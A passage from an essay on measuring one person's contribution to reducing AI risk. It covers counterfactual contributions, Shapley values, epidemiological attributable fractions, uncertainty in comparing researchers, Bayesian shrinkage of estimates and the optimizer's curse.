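| She leaves the field, and the lab hires nobody | 6 | 10 |
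| She does independent research worth 4 microdooms, and the lab hires Ben | 17 | −1 |

If we already know that Ana would have left the field, better information about the lab's hiring plans could help us work out which of the first two rows is right, but nothing we learn about the lab can settle whether to compare her work with leaving the field or with independent research. If she has firm plans, we can ask what she would have done instead. But someone might equally want to compare her work with a world in which she had fallen ill, where her plans are irrelevant. Her contribution is undefined until the speaker chooses a comparison, so three people who report 3, 10 and −1 may be making different comparisons without disagreeing.

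The same ambiguity affects votes. Gelman, King and Boscardin calculate the probability that a vote is decisive for someone choosing between voting for one candidate and not voting, and point out that it is higher for someone choosing between the two candidates. Switching candidates changes the margin by two votes instead of one, so the same ballot is about twice as likely to be decisive.

The result also depends on how many people the comparison removes. Each person's D is the effect of removing that person alone. One reader of Gelman's 2024 post argued that voting is rational because the outcome would be worse if all rational people stayed at home, which is true but describes the effect of removing a large group.

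D can have a value even when the alternative depends on chance. Suppose that without Ana the lab would have been equally likely to hire Ben or nobody, depending on which of two managers was on holiday. There may then be no fact about which it would have done. But D is a difference between probabilities, so it can be the average of the first two rows, 6.5 microdooms. This requires a description of the alternative that is complete enough to give each outcome a probability.

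For most practical purposes, a person can describe the relevant alternative. Someone choosing between two jobs should compare those two jobs, and a funder should ask what the applicant will do without the grant.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists approximate what would have happened without a particular scientist by studying unexpected deaths. The timing of such a death is unrelated to how well the research was going, so the change in other people's work afterwards is good evidence of the scientist's effect on it.

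In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 academic "superstars" who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. For a star with 20 collaborators of average productivity, this loss equals the output of 1 to 1.6 such researchers, on top of the star's own work. A comparison between a job's holder and the runner-up misses this effect if it counts only what each would produce alone.

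Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the fields of 452 life scientists who died at the peak of their abilities with similar fields whose star scientists had lived. The number of articles by the dead scientists' collaborators fell sharply, but the number by other scientists rose by 8% on average, according to the abstract quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). These articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

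Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field* reports that collaborators published about 20% fewer papers while the field's total output rose by about 5%. Azoulay explains in the article that a close network of collaborators makes it harder for outsiders to make their mark, even if the star does not actively block anyone.

Measured by the number of papers, outsiders more than replaced these scientists. This is surprising, since one would expect a leading scientist to be among the hardest people to replace, and it should make anyone cautious about assuming that a famous safety researcher's D is large. The scientists' total contribution could still have been large, because they died after making their discoveries, which stayed available to everyone who came later. The studies measure only what a few more years of their presence would have added. The newcomers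 also left other fields, as in the displacement chain, and the increase in one field's output does not include what those other fields lost.

The life sciences also have many people who could move into a field when a leading scientist dies. AI safety had about 1,100 workers in 2025, so fewer outsiders may be ready to take over a specialised line of work in time. Papers are a poor measure of risk reduction, because a 5% rise in output doesn't make up for the missing 20% if that included the one result that mattered.

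### What training programmes can measure

The evidence on replaceability in AI safety itself is much thinner. Hazem guessed a 30% chance that nobody equally good would fill a role, but is not sure how anyone could measure it. The closest thing to data in the post is a pair of growth rates from MATS, a large programme that trains safety researchers. According to a 2025 LessWrong article that Hazem cites, applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold.

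If both rates continued for three years, there would be almost six times as many applications but only twice as many researchers. Hazem takes the difference as a sign that an equally good person is not always available to fill a role. But the difference could also arise because organisations lack the money or senior staff to take on more people. In that case, good applicants are competing for a limited number of places, and each successful one is easy to replace. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how good the rejected applicants are. Hazem has also warned that more numbers in the post may be wrong, so the rates are uncertain.

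A programme could learn more by comparing the later careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able, so any difference would mostly be due to the programme. Economists use the same design to study research grants. If 60% of those who just got in were working in AI safety three years later, compared with 45% of those who just missed out, the programme would have raised such applicants' chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points. But some of those who got in may hold jobs that those who missed out would otherwise have got. In the extreme case, the programme would have changed who works in the field without increasing the number of researchers.

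## Dividing credit when many people contribute

D is the effect of removing one person while everyone else carries on, and the D values of a group's members often add up to more or less than the group's effect. For example, if two safety researchers, Farah and Leo, together avert 100 microdooms, their D values may not add up to 100.

- Suppose the result needs both of them, because only Farah can find a certain flaw in an AI system and only Leo can repair it. Removing either one loses everything, so each has a D of 100 microdooms and the sum is 200.
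- Suppose either would have been enough, because each found and repaired the flaw independently. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a D of 0 and the sum is 0.

The two contributions are sure to add up to the total only if neither person's effect depends on the other. For example, they might work on unrelated problems and avert 60 and 40 microdooms.

The same thing happens in larger groups. In an example from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins with the votes of two of the three judges. The debater and both of those judges each made the difference between winning and losing, so three people are fully responsible for one victory. The opposite happens in Jurkovic's logarithmic model, where each extra person adds less than the one before, so the separate contributions of its 350 people add up to only about a sixth of what the group achieved.

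### Diseases with more than 100% of their causes

Epidemiologists often find that the contributions of separate causes add up to more than 100%. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the share of cases that would not occur if people were no longer exposed to it. It measures the counterfactual contribution of a cause rather than a person. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports that the separate fractions add up to almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung cancer.

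Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, show how this happens in a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease. Smoking and asbestos cause 21 of the cases jointly, and smoking without asbestos causes another 9. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71%. The sum is 157% because the 21 joint cases count twice. (The article prints 61% and 147%, which do not match its own counts.)

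The fractions can therefore correctly add up to more than 100%, because the same case can be prevented in more than one way. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes this as an opportunity for prevention. But it would be a mistake to treat the total as the effect of removing all the causes.

Some mismatches do come from faulty arithmetic. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes two exposures that never occur in the same person. Their calculated fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44.4% of cases. The total is too high because the formula measures each fraction against a population without the other exposure. Measured against the actual number of cases, the fractions are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. Farah and Leo would make the same mistake if each divided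 their own contribution by a total that left out the other's.

The size of a contribution also depends on which other causes are present. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components that produce a disease only in certain combinations, so the strength of one component depends on how common the others are. If there were only a 10% chance of someone like Leo being there to repair the flaw, the same work by Farah would have an expected contribution of 10 microdooms instead of 100.

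One way to make the shares add up to 100% is to give combinations of factors their own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for deaths from oesophageal cancer, where the fractions for smoking, alcohol, high body mass index, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco add up to 115.8%. The recalculation assigns about 42% of deaths to the five factors acting separately, 33% to their combinations and 25% to other causes. If the result needs both Farah and Leo, this approach would assign all 100 microdooms to the pair and none to either person alone.

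### Lewontin's bricklayers

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Lewontin argued that nobody can divide a result among causes that interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. It is just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

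Scientists often ask how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objected that this is different from asking how much of one person's height is due to genes, and that the answer depends on the population. Genes may account for little of the variation because they have little effect, or because everyone has the same ones. Likewise, if every safety team has a good engineer, engineering skill explains none of the difference between successful and unsuccessful teams, even if no team could succeed without it.

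Lewontin thought that scientists should study the "norm of reaction", which lists the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for Farah and Leo has four entries: the number of microdooms averted by both, by Farah alone, by Leo alone and by neither. These entries show what would happen if one or both of them were missing, but we need a further rule to divide the credit between them.

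### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much each adds on joining. The Shapley value is the average of what a person adds over all possible orders. For person i:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, s is the number of people in a group S, and v(S) is the number of microdooms that S would avert by itself. The sum covers every group that leaves out person i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the fraction of possible joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, join before person i. The second bracket is how many more microdooms the group would avert once person i joins.

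Two people can join in only two orders, each with a weight of one half. If the result needs both people, Farah adds 0 when she joins first and 100 when she joins second, so her Shapley value is 50. If either is enough, she adds 100 when she joins first and 0 when she joins second, so her value is again 50. Leo's value is also 50 in both cases, so the two values add up to 100, but they no longer show whether Farah is indispensable or redundant.

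The shares become unequal when people have different roles. Suppose, following an example in *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), that Farah leads a project that nobody else could lead. The project needs one engineer, and either Leo or Mei could do the job.

| Order of joining | Farah adds | Leo adds | Mei adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah, Leo, Mei | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Farah, Mei, Leo | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Leo, Farah, Mei | 100 | 0 | 0 |
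| Mei, Farah, Leo | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo, Mei, Farah | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mei, Leo, Farah | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Farah's D is 100, while Leo and Mei each have a D of 0 because the other could step in. The Shapley value gives them some credit for being replaceable parts of something that needed one of them. With more engineers, more of the credit goes to Farah. She adds nothing only if she joins first, so with k engineers her share is k/(k + 1), and the engineers divide the rest. With seven of them, she gets 87.5 and each engineer gets 1.8. (Sempere, who suspected such a rule but had not proved it, gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six.)

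Sempere lists four properties that together determine the Shapley value:

- The values add up to the total.
- People who contribute equally get equal values.
- Someone who never adds anything gets zero.
- The value for two steps together is the sum of the values for each step.

This is a strong argument for the Shapley value for anyone who wants a rule with these properties, but it does not refute Lewontin. The Shapley value credits the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks with half the wall each, even if one worked for an hour and the other for a week. It does this because it treats equally necessary people as equal, which is a choice that no measurement of the wall could confirm.

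### Sempere's case for using Shapley values

Sempere argues that altruists who work with others should maximise their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual contributions. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10 units. Each can claim a counterfactual contribution of 15 for the joint project, but 10 for a separate one. Sempere concludes that people who maximise their counterfactual contributions would choose the joint project, although the separate projects do 20 units of good in total. The Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so people who maximise their Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

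However, each donor's choice between 15 and 10 depends on what the other does. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, her $1,000 would do nothing for the joint one, so she should fund a separate project too. If she expects him to fund the joint project, she should join him. Counterfactual reasoning therefore does not force them into the worse plan, but it can keep them there.

Double counting is a clearer problem. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of bednets, their counterfactual contributions are $1.2 million and $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, but the two organisations distributed only $1.4 million worth of nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the correct $1.4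 million.

Counterfactual credit can also understate the price of a microdoom. If averting one microdoom requires $1 million from each of four funders, each can truthfully report that it averted a microdoom for $1 million, the price Linch was comfortable paying, even though together they spent $4 million. Sempere makes the same point about saving a life, where the Shapley price is four times the counterfactual price if four parties are all necessary.

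Counterfactual contributions can also add up to zero when people have achieved something or done harm together. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, so people would have had it even if one of them hadn't, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Similarly, if ten people release copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage, none of them makes a counterfactual difference because the others' releases would have done the same damage. The Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame.

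### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects a simpler way of dividing credit, the "Share-of-the-Total View", on which each member of a group produces an equal share of the group's total benefit. He counts this as the first of five mistakes in "moral mathematics" and gives two cases against it.

In the first case, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to do so, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so the fifth should apparently join them. But the four would save the miners anyway, so the fifth would save no one by joining them, and the ten people elsewhere would die.

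In the second case, only four people are available, and all of them are needed to rescue 100 people. One of the four could instead save 50 people elsewhere. If the four share credit equally, that person's share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so they should apparently leave, but then the 100 people die and only 50 are saved.

Parfit tries to repair the view by adjusting each person's share for their effect on everyone else's. In the first case, the fifth person's share of 20 falls to zero, because joining lowers the share of each of the other four by five lives. In the second, a rescuer's share of 25 rises to 100, because the other three could not have saved anyone without that rescuer. These adjusted shares are the counterfactual contributions. Parfit accepts that each of the four rescuers saves 100 lives, with the others' help.

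But Parfit thinks people should also consider what they do together with others. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither person makes a difference, but Parfit says both act wrongly because they kill the victim together. By the same reasoning, we can say that Farah and Leo together averted 100 microdooms, when either alone would have been enough, without crediting each with 50. Parfit's view also helps Alice and Bob, since he says people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and, if they can, persuade it to do so.

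### When the others have already decided

Toby Ord recommended Parfit's chapter in a reply to Sempere and applied its lesson to Alice and Bob. If Bob has irrevocably paid $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a separate one. If she followed the Shapley values from before, 7.5 and 10, she would choose the separate project, which adds less. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes Ord's suggestion to use Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live". Bob's payment is then part of the circumstances, so Alice is the only contributor left and her Shapley value equals her D of 15.

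That article argues that large funders can rarely treat one another's choices as fixed, because they deal with one another year after year and each adjusts to what the others do. It criticises GiveWell for asking whether its grants would lead other health funders to give less, when GiveWell could cooperate with them to do the most good overall.

The article also describes three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The article raises the concern that funders would therefore invest too little. One commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try, but that the figure should be higher if the others might drop out.

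The commenter then gave a case where Shapley values lead to too much work. Suppose success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2, and two teams also have 2, but three teams have only 1. The third team adds 1 unit of expected value and costs 2, so it should stay out. But if all three take part, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so a team that joins whenever its Shapley value is positive will join. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, answered that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options.

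Including those options can also fix the Shapley value in Parfit's second case. The person who could save 50 people elsewhere adds 50 lives when joining first, second or third, and 100 when joining last. The average is 62.5, more than the 50 they would get by leaving. This works in general if v(S) is the best that each smaller group could do. A plan that saves ten more lives in total then raises each of the n people's values by 10/n, so they all prefer the plan with the highest total. But anyone who can do this calculation already knows which plan that is and can choose it without working out the shares.

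### Who counts as a contributor

A Shapley value also depends on whether we count a group as one participant or several. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state with 10 million people vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. The reminders are useless without the government, so the charity gets credit for half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, or 250,000. If we instead count the government as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets one eleventh, or about 45,000. This change in counting alone raises the charity's cost per vaccination from $0.40 to $2.20.

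In the same way, if Leo turns out to be a team of nine indispensable people, Farah's Shapley value drops from 50 to 10, while her D is still 100. Adding irrelevant people doesn't change anyone else's share, because they get zero. But it is hard to decide where to stop when adding people who did matter, such as the funders, the teachers and the engineers who built the computers.

The calculation also needs far more information than D. To find Farah's D, we have to imagine one world without her. An exact Shapley calculation for 20 people with different roles requires estimating what each of more than a million groups would have achieved, and for 350 people the number of groups has 106 digits. Sempere suggests that approximations may be good enough, but someone still has to guess the result for each sampled group, and almost none of those groups ever existed.

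### "She accounts for 1% of the field's impact"

This statement has a definite meaning if the person's effect does not depend on anyone else's. Suppose a field averts 10,000 microdooms, and she would avert 100 of them whatever the others did. Her D and her Shapley value are then both 100, so her share is 1% on either measure.

If her work interacts with other people's, the statement can still be a definite claim about D, namely that the field would have averted 1% less without her. Such percentages need not add up to 100%. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, the field would have averted 0.05% less without any one of its 350 people, and these percentages add up to 17%. Dividing the same total equally gives each person 0.29%, which is also the Shapley value because everyone in the model is interchangeable.

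A funder deciding whether to renew her grant while the rest of the field carries on needs to know her D, but someone deciding whether to support the field at all needs to know the effect of the whole group. Shares that add up to 100% are useful for dividing a prize or letting several funders report their results without double counting, but the people involved must first agree on a rule and a list of contributors.

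The choice of measure also affects comparisons. In the project that needs one engineer, Farah's Shapley value is four times Leo's. But her D is 100 and his is 0, so the ratio of her D to his is undefined.

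## Why a comparison can be more certain than either estimate

When two people are both clearly reducing the risk, we may know the ratio of their contributions much better than either amount. Suppose Ines and Tom both study how to detect that an AI system is deceiving its users. A colleague may have no idea whether such research averts one microdoom per person or a thousand, and still have good reasons to think that Ines contributes about three times as much as Tom, perhaps because other teams use her methods and rarely use his. A ratio is hard to interpret if either person may be raising the risk, and we cannot calculate one if the contribution we are dividing by is zero.

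### How the shared factor drops out

Each person's contribution, V, is the product of a shared factor and an own factor. The shared factor covers everything that affects both contributions equally, such as how dangerous AI is. The own factor covers what is particular to the person, such as their skill and choice of project. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add:

log V(Ines) = log shared + log own(Ines)

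log V(Tom) = log shared + log own(Tom)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the logarithm of the ratio:

log [V(Ines) / V(Tom)] = log own(Ines) − log own(Tom)

The shared factor is gone, so a mistake about it cannot affect the ratio.

Suppose the 90% interval for the shared factor spans three orders of magnitude, the interval for each person's own factor spans one, and the errors are independent. To find the width of the interval for a product, we square the widths for its factors, add them and take the square root. The interval for each person's contribution then spans √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 orders of magnitude, or about 1,450-fold. The shared factor cancels in the ratio, so the interval for the ratio spans only √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 orders of magnitude, or about 26-fold.

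If the midpoints are 30 microdooms for Ines and 10 for Tom, her interval runs from 0.8 to 1,100 microdooms and his from 0.3 to 380. The interval for the ratio of her contribution to his is much narrower, from 0.6 to 15, but the comparison is still rough. If the uncertainty follows bell curves on the logarithmic scale, there is an 87% chance that the colleague is right that Ines contributes more than Tom.

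Someone who sees only the two separate intervals cannot work this out. If they assume the two estimates are independent, they will calculate a ratio that spans a factor of about 30,000 and only a 64% chance that Ines contributes more.

### When the comparison is less certain

Dividing the estimate for Ines by the estimate for Tom removes the shared uncertainty but adds the uncertainty in Tom's own factor. When the errors are independent, the ratio is more certain than the estimate for Ines only if the shared factor is more uncertain than Tom's own factor. For example, if the shared factor spans half an order of magnitude and each person's own factor spans one and a half, each absolute estimate spans a factor of 38 and the ratio spans a factor of about 130.

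Equivalently, if the two people's own factors are equally uncertain, the comparison is more certain than either estimate when the logarithms of their contributions have a correlation above 0.5. The correlation is 0.9 in the first example and 0.1 in the second.

The factors specific to each person may also be correlated. If Ines's methods work only on AI systems like today's and Tom's work only on very different ones, evidence that her methods will be useful is also evidence that his won't be. In the first example, a correlation of −0.5 between these factors would widen the ratio's interval from 26-fold to 54-fold.

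A factor cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both contributions in the same way. Suppose Ines removes 0.01% of the starting risk, while Tom closes off one route to catastrophe and so averts 10 microdooms whatever the starting risk is. If the starting risk is 20%, Ines averts 20 microdooms, twice as many as Tom. If it is 2%, she averts 2, a fifth as many as Tom. People with these two p(doom)s will disagree about who contributes more, even if they agree about everything either researcher does.

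### What two people have in common

The table compares two pairs of people: two researchers working on the same technical problem, and a technical researcher with someone who advises governments on AI policy.

| Source of uncertainty | Two technical researchers | Technical researcher and policy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | Cancels | Cancels if both only change the chance of catastrophe |
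| p(doom) | Cancels if both remove a share of the same risk | Cancels in part, since they may address different routes to catastrophe |
| How much technical research can achieve | Cancels | Remains |
| Whether governments will act on advice | Mostly cancels | Remains |
| Whether someone else would do the work | Cancels in part, since they compete for similar jobs | Remains |
| Quality of the person's own work | Remains | Remains |

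Suppose the three orders of magnitude of shared uncertainty about Ines and Tom come from two independent sources, with the starting risk accounting for one order and the effectiveness of technical research for 2.83. If we compare Ines with a policy adviser whose field is just as uncertain for unrelated reasons, only the starting risk cancels. The comparison is then less certain than either estimate, because the ratio spans a factor of about 17,000 while each absolute estimate still spans a factor of 1,450.

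The value of the future greatly affects estimates in lives saved, but not estimates in microdooms. Jurkovic mentions that some people expect 10²⁰ future people and others 10⁴⁰, a disagreement of 20 orders of magnitude. The ratio between a researcher's contribution and a policy adviser's spans a factor of 17,000, which is a much narrower range. So a comparison between the two can be more certain than an estimate of the future lives either saves, but less certain than an estimate of the microdooms either averts.

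### Relative value functions

In 2023 Ozzie Gooen, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed recording estimates in a form that preserves what they have in common. In his example, the benefit of giving an average person $1 is between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life. The range is wide because people's incomes differ and because it is hard to convert money into health. The benefit of $5 might then be between 0.005 and 500 minutes.

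Five dollars is worth about five times as much as one dollar. Nearly all the uncertainty in the two estimates comes from converting dollars into minutes, and that conversion is the same for both amounts. Someone who treats the two ranges as independent will wrongly conclude that the $1 has more than a one-in-three chance of being worth more, and that the ratio between them could be anything from 0.0015 to 17,000.

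Gooen's solution is a relative value function, which is code that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. The code stores how the items depend on each other. For example, it might put the value of $5 at 4.8 to 5 times the value of $1, slightly less than 5 because extra money matters less to someone who already has some. Each simulation uses the same value of $1 for both items, so uncertainty about that value cancels out of the ratio.

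His example also includes two small risks of death. A 0.001% risk is as bad as losing between $10 and $100,000, and a 0.005% risk is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as the 0.001% risk. The table gives the approximate ratio of each row's value to each column's, ignoring the negative sign of the risks of death.

| | $1 | $5 | 0.001% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4.8 to 5 | 1 | |
| 0.001% risk of death | 10 to 100,000 | 2 to 20,000 | 1 |
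| 0.005% risk of death | 50 to 500,000 | 10 to 100,000 | 4.9 to 5 |

An ordinary list of values in dollars contains only the first column, which doesn't show that the larger risk of death is almost exactly five times as bad as the smaller one. A list in dollars could work just as well if it also recorded the correlations, but Gooen says such lists almost never do. With code, the author writes one line for each item instead of filling in every cell by hand.

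The method also helps people who disagree. Two people may differ about whether work on climate change is more valuable than work on nuclear risk, yet agree on how the climate projects compare with each other. They can share that part of the table and argue only about how to convert between the two kinds of work. People can also start comparing projects before finding a good unit, and add the unit later.

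Gooen also describes drawbacks. Writing relative value functions takes specialised skills and new software, and readers need training and good charts to understand the results. The functions have the same limits as any cost-benefit analysis, including the need for a clear counterfactual. A function that handles only pairs of items also cannot give the value of a combination of items that could replace each other.

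None of this reduces the uncertainty in the own factors. If the colleague is wrong about how useful Ines's methods are, the program will reproduce the mistake.

### Research years as a unit

A simpler way to use the cancellation is to choose one kind of researcher as the standard and measure everyone else against it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did this when it compared programmes that bring people into the field. Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity. The scientist must work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with misleading inputs.

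Other people's work is weighted relative to this standard. If one hour of a scientist's time is worth two hours of an engineer's, the engineer produces half a QARY a year. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it, so it is a counterfactual measure. By this measure, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced 150 QARYs and a $350,000 student group produced 50.

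We can compare the event with the student group without knowing how many microdooms a QARY averts. If a QARY averts between 0.01 and 10, that thousandfold uncertainty applies equally to both and cancels out.

The weights don't cancel out, however. In a discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one person defends counting an average scientist as ten average PhD students by saying that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations. A reader replies that they can't find the tenfold weight in the published code, where the ability settings are all one. A different weight would change any comparison between students and scientists.

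The Center treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, partly because early researchers can have a large influence on a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research in eight years' time, roughly when today's third-year undergraduates would finish a PhD. For someone who expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, because more advanced AI systems will be available to study, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research in eight years' time. The two views therefore differ by a factor of 26 on the value of the same future work. The discount rate affects how student programmes rank against professional ones, but it doesn't change the order of the professional programmes, because they all affect research at about the same time.

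The unit's biggest gap is that it counts only research. A politician, lobbyist or military leader who lowers the risk produces no QARYs. The Center suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, which would at least keep an organisation's priorities consistent. But when comparing Ines with the policy adviser, that exchange rate would contain all the uncertainty that failed to cancel.

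### How an adjustment can reverse a ranking

Even when a comparison is useful, the person with the higher estimate may not be the better choice. Karnofsky explains why in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which argues for adjusting rough estimates towards a prior. For example, most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than another's average of 5 stars from three reviews.

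Karnofsky describes how the website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by effectively giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. That rule would lower the first restaurant's rating to 3.97 stars and the second's only to 4.70.

For estimates without a number of reviews, Karnofsky used a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. If the prior and the estimation error both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate. The weight on the estimate is:

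weight = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

The spreads here are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of cases fall within one spread of the centre.

Suppose we measure two researchers, A and B, against a typical one, whose contribution is 1×. True contributions have a spread of one order of magnitude, which means that about two-thirds of researchers contribute between 0.1× and 10×. Someone estimates A at 100×, with an error of two orders of magnitude, and B at 10×, with an error of half an order. We do the adjustment on the logarithmic scale:

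| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100× | 10× |
| Weight on the estimate | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Adjusted logarithm | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Adjusted midpoint | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Adjusted average | 21× | 11× |

A's raw estimate is ten times B's. After adjustment, B's midpoint is 2.5 times A's, and B is more likely than not to be the better researcher.

A still has the higher average, though, because its true contribution remains much more uncertain than B's. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk would therefore choose A in this example.

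This result depends on the assumption that researchers' contributions differ greatly. If the spread of true contributions is half an order of magnitude instead of a whole one, B leads on both measures, with a midpoint of 3.2× to A's 1.3× and an average of 4.4× to A's 2.4×. So to choose between A and B, a funder needs to know how much researchers' contributions differ, and the evidence on that is poor.

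### Replies to Karnofsky

Karnofsky drew a stronger conclusion for claims with almost no evidence behind them. Suppose the prior for an action's value is centred at 0 with a spread of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error as large as X itself. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.4 for a claim of 2 and about 0.1 for a claim of 10. The more extravagant the claim, the lower its adjusted value, which would protect people from Pascal's mugging.

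One critic replied that this works only because the prior almost rules out large values. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is more than 10²¹ times less likely than a value at the mean. The critic argued that nobody has grounds for that much confidence about charities that reduce existential risk. Karnofsky answered that he did not think priors ruled out very large benefits, and that the possibility of an enormous benefit was not enough to disqualify a charity or to prove it a good one.

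Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but rejected the shape of the prior. Bell curves on a logarithmic scale do not fit even health programmes exactly, because some do harm and others save so much money that they cost nothing overall. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities working on a certain disease. If the cost per life saved varied by four orders of magnitude across the middle 95% of those working on the disease, a typical charity would save a life for about $4,500, compared with about $260 if it varied by only one.

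The funder could also apply a prior twice. Suppose a colleague first thinks of 1,000× for researcher A, decides that this is implausible and reports 100×. The colleague has already used a prior, so adjusting the 100× again would lower it too much. To avoid this, the funder has to know how the colleague arrived at the number, which even the colleague may not know.

Amodei did not recommend using his formula for exact calculations, because the inputs are too hard to estimate. He thought its purpose was to show that a raw estimate can mislead. Karnofsky shared his doubt about exact calculations and, where a formula would be too rough, preferred to give an intuition and say that it was one.

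### The optimizer's curse

When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In an example quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average, with an error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so someone who chooses that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

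The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because luck then has less influence on which option ranks first. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for equally spaced options. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, compared with the 0.22 reported in the original paper. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

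In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate for the option that ranks highest, which may still be the best choice. A funder's estimate of the winning applicant's contribution is therefore probably too high, even if the applicant deserved to win.

Picking the option with the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 15 "grounded" programmes with 15 "speculative" ones. The true effects of the two kinds had the same average and spread, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative programmes. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice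 as many lives.

The same weighting formula corrects the problem in the simulation. True effects have a spread of 100 lives, and the errors have a spread of 50 for grounded estimates and 200 for speculative ones, so the evaluator multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then chooses a grounded programme 90% of the time, and the choice between the two kinds is correct 75% of the time. Speculative programmes are not always worse, however. If their true effects, like their errors, varied four times as much as those of grounded programmes, their estimates would get the same weight of 0.8, and the best of them would usually be much better than the best grounded programme.

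A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor could mislead people, because the benefits of safety research are much harder to estimate. The same concern applies within AI safety, for example when a funder compares a researcher pursuing an untested theory with one who has a record of useful results.

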